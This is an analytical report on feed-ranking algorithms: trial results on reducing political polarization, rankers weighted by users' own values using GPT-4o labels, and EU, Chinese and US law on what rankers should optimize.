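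Participants reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms. The survey asked whether in the past two weeks they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 SD. This estimate is larger than the one for polarization and equally precise, so the evidence that the rankers worsened participants' experience is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the rankers needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

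People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The organisers don't know why. The extension recorded averages of only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X, so the changes were roughly 7%, 11% and 11%. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, which is true in minutes. Facebook might not consider a 7% drop in users' time small, since it weakened its "bad for the world" demotions because they reduced visits.

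The results for each ranker show how much these averages hide. An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | News knowledge (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
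| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Two rankers significantly reduced polarization, but both results become borderline after a standard correction for testing five rankers at once. The differences between rankers are also too uncertain to say which worked best. The second ranker, which promoted compassion and penalised hostility, significantly reduced polarization, while the first, which did not penalise hostility, had no significant effect. The trial could not reliably tell those two apart, so it does not show that promoting compassion works only if the ranker also penalises hostility. The second ranker has the best overall record, since it reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experience, though they spent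 less time on Facebook.

Add News was meant to inform people, but there is no sign that it did. The test showed participants five recent headlines, some of them altered to be false, and asked which events had really happened. Add News lowered scores by an estimated 0.089 SD, which isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.22 to a rise of about 0.04, so a large gain in knowledge is unlikely. Five headlines are a crude test, and people may have learned things it didn't cover. Still, a ranker designed to increase knowledge reduced hostility instead, much as bridging failed to produce the most agreement in the experiment by Burton and colleagues.

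More worryingly, across all five rankers, news knowledge fell by 0.147 SD among people who didn't identify with or lean towards the Democrats, while Democrats' news knowledge did not change significantly. This is one of 24 subgroup comparisons, so it could be a fluke, but it is significant at the 1% level and deserves a follow-up.

The time figures for all rankers combined may describe only the two Jigsaw rankers. In the supplement, the combined figures match those for the Jigsaw rankers almost exactly on every platform, and averaging the five estimates for X gives a rise of 0.13 minutes, not 0.32. This is probably because the analysis compared people on the same date who were also the same number of days past their start. The control group had the same assigned start date as the Jigsaw rankers, which began a month before the others, so there may have been nobody to compare the other three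 groups with. If so, the finding that better ranking increases time on X applies to the Jigsaw rankers, and Diverse Approval is a clear exception to it.

### How much the trial can support

Pooling the rankers suits the team's question of whether researchers can reduce polarization by changing a ranker. The team committed to pooling in advance, so it could not have picked the most flattering combination afterwards. But a pooled average describes a mixture of rankers that no platform would adopt. Polarization is also one of several primary outcomes in the registered plan. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) lists it fourth, after mental health and two measures of partisan violence. If none of the rankers had any effect, ten independent outcomes would still produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time.

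All five estimates for polarization point in the same direction. The organisers take this as a sign that many kinds of ranker might work, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all five groups were compared with the same control group. If the control group's members happened to become unusually hostile, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarization. The earlier result on X is better evidence that the effect is real, because it came from different people and a different ranker.

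More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, but only about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the sample. Only 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout did not differ detectably between the groups, so the comparison with the control group is probably fair. It is less clear how well the results apply to other people, because those willing to let researchers alter three feeds for months may be unusually patient or short of money.

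The sample also leaned left, with 62% identifying as Democrats or leaning Democratic. All participants did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and the extension did not work on their phones. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the rankers started, the effect on polarization fell to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. The smaller sample explains part of the lost significance, but not the smaller estimate. So it is uncertain whether reranking Facebook and Reddit alone would reduce polarization.

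The trial lasted six months, but the polarization results cover a shorter period. The two follow-up surveys took place in the week before the election and in the days before the January inauguration, when the rankers had been running for three to four months. Three of the rankers had reached Facebook only on October 21, a week or two before the first follow-up. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the lasting effect, because users usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranker. That is reasonable for the January survey, but the published estimate combines both surveys.

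They also give three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankers. The platform could change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, so their friends would see fewer too. And politicians, journalists and other creators would have a reason to write differently if constructive posts reached more people.

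The first reason is strong, since a larger dose should usually have a larger effect. The third has some support from Facebook's history, in which political parties in Poland and Spain said the ranker had pushed them towards attacks. But creators might learn to sound compassionate without being kinder, which would make Jigsaw's scores a worse proxy. Users could also leave a platform after years of a worse experience. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found that other ways of reducing polarization, mostly one-off conversations or exercises, shift the thermometer by 5.4 points on average, though it raised doubts about how long this lasts. A ranker can affect every user every day, so a small effect could still matter.

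### Whether less polarization is better

Researchers and judges chose the trial's goals without input from the participants. In the recruitment survey, the team told people it was "trying to make a better user experience" and would make small changes to what they saw. Participants consented and could remove the extension, but they didn't know which ranker they had or how it was meant to affect their feelings. Withholding this made the experiment more reliable, but it also means that staying in the trial doesn't show that participants wanted less polarization.

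Stray and colleagues defend the goal by distinguishing disagreement, which they accept as basic to democracy, from hostility. In their view, strong loyalty to one's own side is dangerous when combined with hostility to the other, because the combination makes compromise harder, weakens support for democratic rules and can lead to violence. They acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find little evidence linking affective polarization to violence or undemocratic attitudes. Their own trial can't settle the question, because although support for violence did not fall along with polarization, polarization fell so little that any resulting change in support for violence would be hard to detect.

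An obvious objection is that some hostility is deserved. Suppose the town's council had faked the vehicle counts to get the main street closed. Residents who learned of it would feel colder towards the council's supporters, and a ranker that prevented this would do so by hiding the fraud from them. The same is true of a national party that tries to overturn an election. A thermometer records how people feel about a party but not what the party has done, so it counts a justified loss of respect as harm.

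The index also counts some doubtful changes as improvements. If someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other 40 grows disgusted with politics and gives both 10, the gap falls from 40 to zero and the index counts them as less polarized. This is a practical problem because about half the measured change came from people cooling towards their own side. The rise in general trust suggests that participants were not simply becoming cynical, but the index alone could not have shown this.

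The Stanford objective may not avoid the objection, even though it demotes posts for expressing antidemocratic attitudes rather than for criticising a party. A post must express four of the eight attitudes to be demoted, and Piccardi and colleagues found that four of them tend to occur together: dislike of the other party's supporters, reluctance to have contact with them, general distrust and doubt about facts that favour their party. A post could therefore drop far down the feed without supporting violence or breaking any democratic rule. The language model also has to judge from the text whether someone is rejecting an inconvenient fact or correctly rejecting a false claim. In addition, the rule flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats', a difference that may be accurate but would be awkward for a company accused of bias.

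A better reply is that much hostility rests on mistakes. The team behind Challenging Stereotypes cites research showing that people think the other party's supporters are more extreme than they are. If a ranker reduces hostility by correcting that belief, it leaves people both warmer and better informed. The trial offers little support for this. Overall, the rankers did not detectably change participants' beliefs about the other party's support for violence. Participants under Challenging Stereotypes moved slightly towards expecting more support for violence, though that result is significant only at the 10% level. Participants may have corrected other beliefs that the survey didn't cover, but to show that depolarization is warranted, a trial would have to measure how accurate people's beliefs about their opponents are, as well as how warmly they feel towards them.

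Leaving feeds alone isn't neutral either. Michelle Lam, one of the Stanford researchers, told Stanford HAI that social media "already embeds values", usually without defining them, and research has shown that X's feed shifts political opinions. These are good reasons to examine a ranker's effects and choose its values openly, but they don't show that lower affective polarization is the right value or that academics should choose it.

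Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) suggests that users could eventually apply such changes to their own feeds. Several members of the Challenge's team are working on this with GreenEarth, a project to offer similar rankers on Bluesky and related apps. Letting users choose a ranker would remove the problem of consent, but the people who most enjoy despising the other party would probably be the least likely to choose one.

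## Feeds weighted by the user's own values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that orders posts by the values they express, using weights that each user sets. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, researchers chose the goals of all five rankers. When users type a request, they usually name a topic, but a weight on caring or tradition can apply to posts about football results as well as posts about elections. The list of values must be short enough to fit on a screen and broad enough to cover most posts. The team took its list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

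### Nineteen values in a circle

Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people in many different situations and that matter more to some people than to others. He traces them to three things every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with one another, and the survival and welfare of groups. His original theory, published in 1992, had ten values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided them more finely into 19, which fall into four groups:

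| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, equality and justice, nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

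The theory arranges the values in a circle, where values that are easier to act on together are closer. Defying an authority expresses independence and suits a taste for excitement but conflicts with obeying rules, so independence is next to stimulation and far from obedience.

To test this, researchers show people short descriptions of different people and ask how closely they resemble each one. They then map the values, placing two close together if the same people tend to hold both. In 2010 Schwartz and his team tried 57 descriptions, three for each value, on 6,059 people in ten countries, about two-thirds of them students. The map largely matched the predicted order. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast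 majority of groups, and two more in most of them.

The evidence for the circle is stronger than the evidence for exactly 19 values. Schwartz called his original division of the circle "arbitrary", and later work compares it to dividing a continuous range of colours. Other researchers had complained that the ten-value questionnaires couldn't cleanly separate neighbouring values, which was one reason for the finer division. But Schwartz and colleagues concede that they had little evidence for dependability as a separate value, and that nature's place on the circle is uncertain. They add that values opposite each other on the circle aren't necessarily the ones that conflict most. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes rival theories, one of which has only two values.

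### From weights to an order

In the system that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built, the language model GPT-4o reads a post's text, images and links. It has definitions of the 19 values and two examples that the researchers labelled by hand. It gives the post a label from 0 to 6 for each value, where 6 means that the post strongly supports it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system sorts posts by

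score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + w₁₉ × v₁₉

Each v is a label and each w is the user's weight for that value. If two posts tie, they stay in X's order.

Suppose three residents of the town that is arguing about its main street see the same four posts. The first wants more tradition (weight 1) and less independent thought (−0.5). The second has the opposite weights, and the third gives both values a weight of 1. The posts and labels are invented.

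| Post | Tradition | Independent thought | First resident | Second resident | Third resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The market has stood here since 1840. Leave it alone." | 6 | 0 | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| "Forget how it's always been. What would you do with an empty street?" | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| "My grandfather taught me to question every council, so I'm questioning this one." | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 7 |
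| The joke about the mayor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first resident's top post ranks last for the second resident. The third resident sees the grandfather post first, although other posts express each value more strongly, because adding the scores favors posts that combine several wanted values.

The scale has no negative labels, so a post that attacks tradition scores 0 on tradition, the same as an unrelated post. Someone who gives tradition more weight will therefore see more posts that praise it, but the ranker won't specifically push down posts that attack it.

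### Whether the labels match people's judgements

The team compared the model's labels with human ratings of about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. On average, the model's label was 0.95 points away from the average human rating. A single person's rating was 1.07 points away from the average of the other raters. The model did at least as well as a single person on 16 of the 19 values.

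This is a fairly easy test, because most posts express few of the values, so most ratings are low. The ratings come from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), which first used a model to find posts likely to express each value. Posts that the model did not pick out for a value received an average rating of only about 0.7 for it, so a program that always answered 0 would have had an average error of about 0.7 on those posts.

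Epstein and colleagues used a stricter test, measuring how closely two raters agreed on the order of the 19 values for a given post. The average rank correlation was only 0.20 between two people, and 0.17 between a person and GPT-4o, which had no labelled examples to learn from in this test. The measure is so harsh that if two people each see a single value in a post, but not the same one, the correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

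Even people trained on the same definitions often saw different values in the same post. When a post warned of a solar storm, one rater praised it for giving people useful information, which the researchers interpret as seeing care for others in it. Another thought of the northern lights and saw humility and a love of nature. Raters disagreed most about caring, humility and dependability. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they would see it in a post, perhaps because they were projecting their own values onto it.

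A ranker can partly allow for differences in what people count as caring. Training GPT-4o on posts with consistent human labels raised its correlation with individual raters to 0.29. Adjusting its labels to each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.33. With this adjustment, users could tell a feed what they count as caring as well as how much of it they want. The feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested did not have this adjustment.

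### Recognising a value-ranked feed

Their two experiments tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by values from one in X's order. In the first, 141 American users of X filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, and the researchers collected up to about 270 posts at a time from each person's own For You feed. Participants then saw two unlabelled lists side by side. One held the top 20 posts for a value they considered important, and the other the top 20 in X's order. They had to say which list contained more of that value.

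They chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Caring was easy to recognise (89.7%) and independent action was harder (62.0%). They did no better than chance at recognising not upsetting others (47.1%).

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed that used their weights, in four rounds with new posts. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved more than one were right 61.5%. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised their feed in about 45% of comparisons with one slider and 23% with more than one.

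Recognition did not fall much further as people moved more sliders, and the planned test for a steady decline found no significant effect. The drop from one slider to several came from an exploratory analysis, though a pilot study had shown the same pattern. This is a problem for a method meant to handle many values at once, because people who adjust several values seem less able to check whether they got what they wanted than people who adjust only one.

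Recognition is also a modest standard, since people can recognise the feed ranked by their values and still dislike it. Neither experiment measured whether participants preferred that feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that recognition doesn't capture every kind of alignment, but defend it as the most direct check that a user's settings have a meaningful effect.

### What people turned up

The 47 participants who could move every slider mostly chose weights that resembled their answers to the questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.39. A perfect match would not necessarily be better, because people may hold a value without wanting to read about it on X. In a separate study, 13 people talked through their choices as they made them. One cared about nature but turned down its weight, explaining that on X "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Another turned up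 the weight on achievement as a way to get more posts about AI.

X's own ranking emphasized pleasure and stimulation most. The feeds people made for themselves contained much more self-transcendence and openness to change, and only slightly more self-enhancement and conservation. All four groups of values increased because the formula tends to rank posts that express values above posts that express none. The preference for openness over conservation may partly reflect the sample, since only 12% of participants in the second experiment were Republicans.

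The researchers also compared the order of posts in these feeds with X's order, using Kendall's tau. It is 1 if every pair of posts is in the same order in both lists, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if half the pairs are in the same order. The average was 0.06, which means about 53% of pairs were in the same order. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The near-zero correlation can't show this on its own, because X had already selected all the posts for each user and tau compares only their order. Sorting the same posts alphabetically would probably also give a value near zero. In a follow-up with 69 people, those who could move every slider recognised their feed against a random order 69.4% of the time, compared with 61.0% against X's order in the main experiment. This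 may mean that X's order already reflected people's wishes a little, but people with only one slider did no better against a random order than against X's. The separate finding that X tends to promote posts that conflict with its users' values is better evidence for this conclusion.

### A longer list without a circle

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) combined six lists of values, three from classic theories in psychology and three from studies of online platforms, including an earlier version of the catalogue by Stray and colleagues. They started with 145 values, removed those that a single post can't express, such as "Diversity of Content", and merged those that usually appeared in the same posts, which left 78. The final list includes accuracy, which is missing from Schwartz's 19 values, but not balance.

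Alexandria is a browser extension that reorders X's feed while the user scrolls. A language model labels each value the user has selected as absent, weak or strong in a post, and the extension adds up the weighted labels. In a check on 12 of the values, the model's labels matched people's judgments 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present at all.

Kolluri and colleagues gave 44 people the full library and 213 others one of the six lists. Those with the full library set a weight for about half of the values on average, and 32% of them set one for even the least popular value. They tended to turn up cheerfulness (average weight 0.47), compassion (0.30) and accuracy (0.28), and to turn down spam (−0.33). In separate interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list.

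The weight people gave a value also depended on which other values were available. Equality averaged 0.50 among people who had only the list it came from, but 0.07 among people with the full library. The researchers suggest that people with more choice replaced it with more specific values, such as compassion or broad-mindedness. Some may have spread their attention over more sliders. Either way, a low weight on equality doesn't show that someone cares little about it.

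Jahanbakhsh and colleagues criticise Alexandria, which some of them also worked on, for not recording which values conflict. The criticism is accurate, but their own ranker hardly uses the circle either, because its formula treats the 19 values as unrelated. They acknowledge that its separate sliders hid some conflicts from users.

Participants' choices did weakly reflect the circle. People tended to give similar weights to neighbouring values and different weights to opposing ones (a correlation of −0.15). This interpretation requires a measure that increases with distance around the circle, but the published formula decreases with distance, which is probably a misprint. The circle would be more useful if the interface used it, for example to warn someone who turned up both tradition and independent thought that few posts would satisfy both. The team calls for tools to help users work through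 such conflicts.

### Personal weights and value pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. Such conflicts are a problem for any ranker, because it must put one post first. Weighting each feed by its user's own values means that nobody has to settle the order of values for everyone. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that across 82 countries, most societies had similar average priorities, but individuals differed substantially. A ranking of values that suited the average citizen would therefore still suit many people badly.

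People also feel these conflicts within themselves, and Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere are torn between openness to change and conservation. A weighted sum resolves the conflict by trading values at a fixed rate. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security 0.25, four points of security are always worth one point of tradition. A pluralist may reasonably deny that values can be traded like this. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that such weights can't express every wish, such as wanting security and caring to count only in posts about politics. They chose weights because users can understand them and platforms already use them, and they suggest also letting users make requests in plain language.

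A feed can also show posts that express a value without serving that value. Someone who turns up the caring slider will see more posts about care, but might do more for their neighbours by closing the app. Even an invented story about a neglected grandmother can get a 6 for caring, and none of the 19 sliders would let a user ask for true stories. The team mainly responds by calling for longer studies, including of users' well-being, because its own experiments lasted only one session.

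Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose the list of values and the names on the sliders for the users. They renamed the self-enhancement group "Personal Growth" to make it easier to understand. But Schwartz's theory associates power and reputation with protecting oneself, and growth mostly with the other side of the circle. A user might turn up "Personal Growth" without wanting posts about power. The researchers say that no list can name every value, so they looked for one that covers the main differences between values. They say other lists could replace Schwartz's, including lists that communities write for themselves.

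People could also use the weights to avoid opposing political views. Kolluri and colleagues point out that values correlate with politics, so a conservative who turns up conservation values, or a liberal who turns up equality, may see less from the other side. Neither team measured whether this happened. One of the 13 people who talked through their choices hoped the sliders would instead show them views from the other side without the "rage-bait".

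Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two protections. A platform could favour posts that express other values but still have broad appeal, or it could limit how far any user's feed departs from the amount of each value that the rest of the population sees. The limit would prevent people from silencing a value completely, but it would most restrict people with unusual values, who have the most to gain from setting their own weights. Somebody would also have to decide how strict the limit should be, which brings back the collective choice that personal weights were supposed to avoid.

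The method does not require users to set the weights themselves. A platform could use the same formula with one set of weights for everyone, and a government could order the platform to give more weight to obedience to rules and less to independent thought. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention the danger of platforms or governments forcing values on people and promise to return to it, but they do not do so in their discussion.

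Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), an earlier commentary by a group that included two of the same researchers, does raise the problem of autocratic governments imposing values from above. It argues that the first step is to make a ranker's values explicit so that people can argue about them. That would help where a company publishes its weights and people are free to object, but it would offer little protection under an autocracy. The commentary also notes that very few users change default settings, so whoever sets the sliders' starting positions would still decide what most people see.

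A record of someone's weights would also be useful to anyone who wants to persuade them. An advertiser or a political campaign could appeal to tradition with one person and to independence with another. Epstein and colleagues suggest requiring advertisers to disclose such targeting and letting people opt out, but they leave open whether platforms or users should control the profiles.

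## Targets for rankers in EU, Chinese and US law

If a ranker has a weight for each value, a government could set the weights, but lawmakers have mostly been less direct. A law can name the target, regulate how a company chooses and checks its own target, or let users opt out of personalised ranking. The EU, China and the United States combine these approaches differently, and a Brazilian election rule shows what can happen when engineers have to turn such a law into code.

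| Law | Target | Procedure | Way out of personalised ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | The company's choice, limited by a list of risks | Disclosure, yearly risk assessment, audit | For all users of the largest platforms |
| China, 2022 provisions | "Mainstream" values | Registration, self-assessment, human intervention | For all users |
| California, SB 976 | The company's choice | Age checks, parental consent | The default for minors |
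| Brazil, 2026 election rule | Equal treatment of candidates | Compliance plans | None, but following a candidate lifts the filter |

### The EU: disclosure, risks and an alternative feed

Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires nearly all online platforms that recommend content to set out the main parameters of their rankers in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A company can meet this duty whether it ranks by predicted replies or by compassion, as long as it discloses this.

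Articles 34 and 35 set further requirements, but only for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, the companies that run these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including how their rankers contribute. The four groups of risk are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being. The companies must then take reasonable measures to reduce these risks, such as testing and adapting their rankers. Outside auditors check their work, and the European Commission can fine the companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

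The Act therefore lists things a ranker must not damage and leaves the company to decide what the ranker should optimize for. The listed items can conflict. Demoting furious posts about an election might improve civic discourse but restrict free expression, which is one of the fundamental rights on the list. The Act doesn't set how much weight each item gets, so the company proposes a balance and the Commission decides whether it is acceptable.

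Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each ranker that isn't based on profiling, which means automatically analysing personal data to predict things like a person's interests. This version need not be chronological. A feed sorted by total likes would qualify, and in the town arguing about its main street, it might show everyone the joke about the mayor first. Switching may not undo a ranker's earlier influence, since people who left X's algorithmic feed in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment kept following the same accounts.

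Enforcement has dealt more with design than with ranking targets. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users who chose one were returned to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the choice last. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned its verification badges, advertising records and data for researchers rather than its ranking. A month later the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of its recommender. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender among the causes. TikTok rejected the finding.

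The main objection is that disclosure changes little. Budzinski and Karg (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* that the Act responds to distorted competition and ideological bias mainly with transparency duties, and conclude that these duties are not enough to prevent the problems. For example, a user who learns that a ranker gives heavy weight to predicted replies still can't change that weight.

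Defenders reply that disclosure is only one part of the system. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, calls Article 27 "some progress" and expects it to achieve more when combined with risk assessments, audits and researchers' access to platform data. Facebook's history gives this reply some support, because the public learned only from leaked documents how the company had weighted angry-face reactions. Article 27 would have required Facebook to disclose that reactions affected ranking, though perhaps not how many points each one earned. An auditor who saw the company's own findings on anger could have asked why it was slow to act on them.

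### China: a target chosen by the state

Article 6 of China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content (English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*).

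Earlier Chinese rules on online content, translated in AppInChina's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, base "positive energy" on "socialist core values". They also list the kinds of content that platforms should encourage, starting with the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Article 11 of the 2022 provisions requires companies to display such content prominently in key places such as home pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows, and to set up ways for staff to intervene manually.

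These rules let officials enforce the vague target without a classifier for mainstream values, because they can open an app and look at the top of the home page. Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the state and submit a self-assessment. Toner and colleagues note that the draft gave supervision to the internet regulator alone. The final version added other authorities, including the telecommunications ministry. Fines under the provisions are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), so large companies probably worry more about the regulators' other powers.

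The same provisions give users rights similar to those in the EU, and go further in one respect. Article 17 requires every provider to let users either choose recommendations that don't target their personal characteristics or turn algorithmic recommendation off. Providers must also let users select or delete the tags that describe them. Article 8 bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

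However, turning off personalisation doesn't remove the state's target. Suppose staff fill three of the ten places on an app's home page with approved stories, and a personalised ranker fills the other seven. If a user turns off personalisation, only those seven places change, and the approved stories stay.

The internet regulator and three other agencies followed the provisions with an enforcement campaign from November 2024 to February 2025. To prevent "information cocoons", they told platforms to stop pushing very similar content at users. They also told platforms to stop manipulating lists of popular topics. The campaign also covered delivery workers' conditions and charging different customers different prices. The instruction on similar content added variety as a state target for rankers. A feed could offer variety within the limits of mainstream values without being politically balanced,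 for example by mixing cooking, sport and approved news but including no criticism of the government.

The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) welcomed the draft's controls on user profiles and its audit requirements, but objected that it overreached by requiring companies to promote mainstream values and to demote content that might upset the economic or social order. The second requirement is especially worrying because an accurate report of a bank failure or a strike might upset that order. A company that isn't sure what it must demote also has a reason to demote more than the state requires.

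According to a summary published by the OECD (2025), the official case for the provisions is that recommendation services should adhere to mainstream values. A defender could add that addiction and unfair prices are real harms, and that the public doesn't choose a private company's target either. That last point is fair, but someone who dislikes one company's target can try another company, whereas the state's target binds every company. People who want to argue against the state's target also need the same platforms to do so.

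### The United States: curation as speech

American law makes it hard for a government to impose a target on a ranker. In 2021 Texas barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida barred them from reducing the reach of posts by or about political candidates. NetChoice, the companies' trade association, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered.

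Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained why Texas probably could not apply its law to Facebook's main feed and YouTube's home page. When a platform selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, it makes expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does, and the First Amendment protects them. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as bias against conservatives, but Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A fairness doctrine for feeds, requiring them to present opposing views, would therefore be hard to defend.

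One objection is that this protects whichever target a platform's owner prefers, even if users dislike it and have few alternatives. The Court answered that government control would be worse. The privacy group EPIC's analysis, *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, points out that the ruling leaves room for regulation. Most of the justices accepted that a state may regulate even curation based on a platform's guidelines if it has a valid reason, but balancing the debate is not a valid reason.

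In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the case did not deal with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards, so the Court left open whether the First Amendment protects them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurring opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, that if people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects the algorithm because it carries out a human editorial choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

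Most large feeds use both predictions and editorial choices. X predicts replies, for example, but its staff decided how much each kind of reply counts. When a platform combines the two in one score, a court can't easily tell which part of the resulting ranking is the company's speech.

Companies also face a legal trade-off in how they describe their rankers. Section 230, a US federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but not for their own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", a federal appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. It reasoned that the algorithm was "not based solely on a user's online inputs", according to the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*. A company may therefore lose some immunity from lawsuits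 if it describes its ranker as an editor, but may lose constitutional protection against regulation if it describes the ranker as a tool for giving users what they want.

### Laws against addictive feeds

Several US states have passed laws restricting personalised feeds for minors. California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", which are personalised from the user's past behaviour, without a parent's verifiable consent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and requires companies to assess by 2027 which users are minors. New York passed a similar law in 2024 and left the details to its attorney general.

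California's definition of an "addictive feed" depends on the data a ranker uses, not on whether anyone becomes addicted. It would cover a feed of accurate science news chosen from a teenager's reading history, but apparently not a feed that showed every teenager the same shocking videos. The definition is crude, but it gives companies a rule they can follow.

Laws that name the harm itself have fared worse in court. Arkansas required platforms to avoid practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, including through recommended content. Goldman (2026), in *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law*, reports that a judge blocked this as too vague. The addiction did not have to be to the platform, and a company would have been liable if a single child became addicted, even if it could not reasonably have foreseen this. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit,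 a federal appeals court, also found parts of a different California law too vague. That law restricted uses of children's data that were "materially detrimental" to them or against their "best interests". Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the law, says in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court asked whether lost sleep or hurt feelings would count as a detriment. An American court would probably also find a duty to uphold mainstream values, or even to protect civic discourse, too vague.

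The Ninth Circuit upheld most of SB 976 in September 2025. Meta, Google and TikTok then challenged the law's application to their own feeds, and on August 5, 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block it. Stanciuc quotes his view that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila reasoned that a platform promotes cat videos because it predicts that a user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. Removing posts about self-harm, by contrast, expresses a moral judgement in his view. Courts in the District of Columbia and New York have relied on the same footnote in cases against Meta and TikTok, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology.

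The comparison of feeds with a mirror is doubtful, because companies choose the weights and Epstein and colleagues found that X tended to promote posts that fitted its users' values poorly. But Davila's legal conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the metaphor. A company can make important choices about weights without meaning to express anything by them, much as a supermarket does when it puts sweets beside the till.

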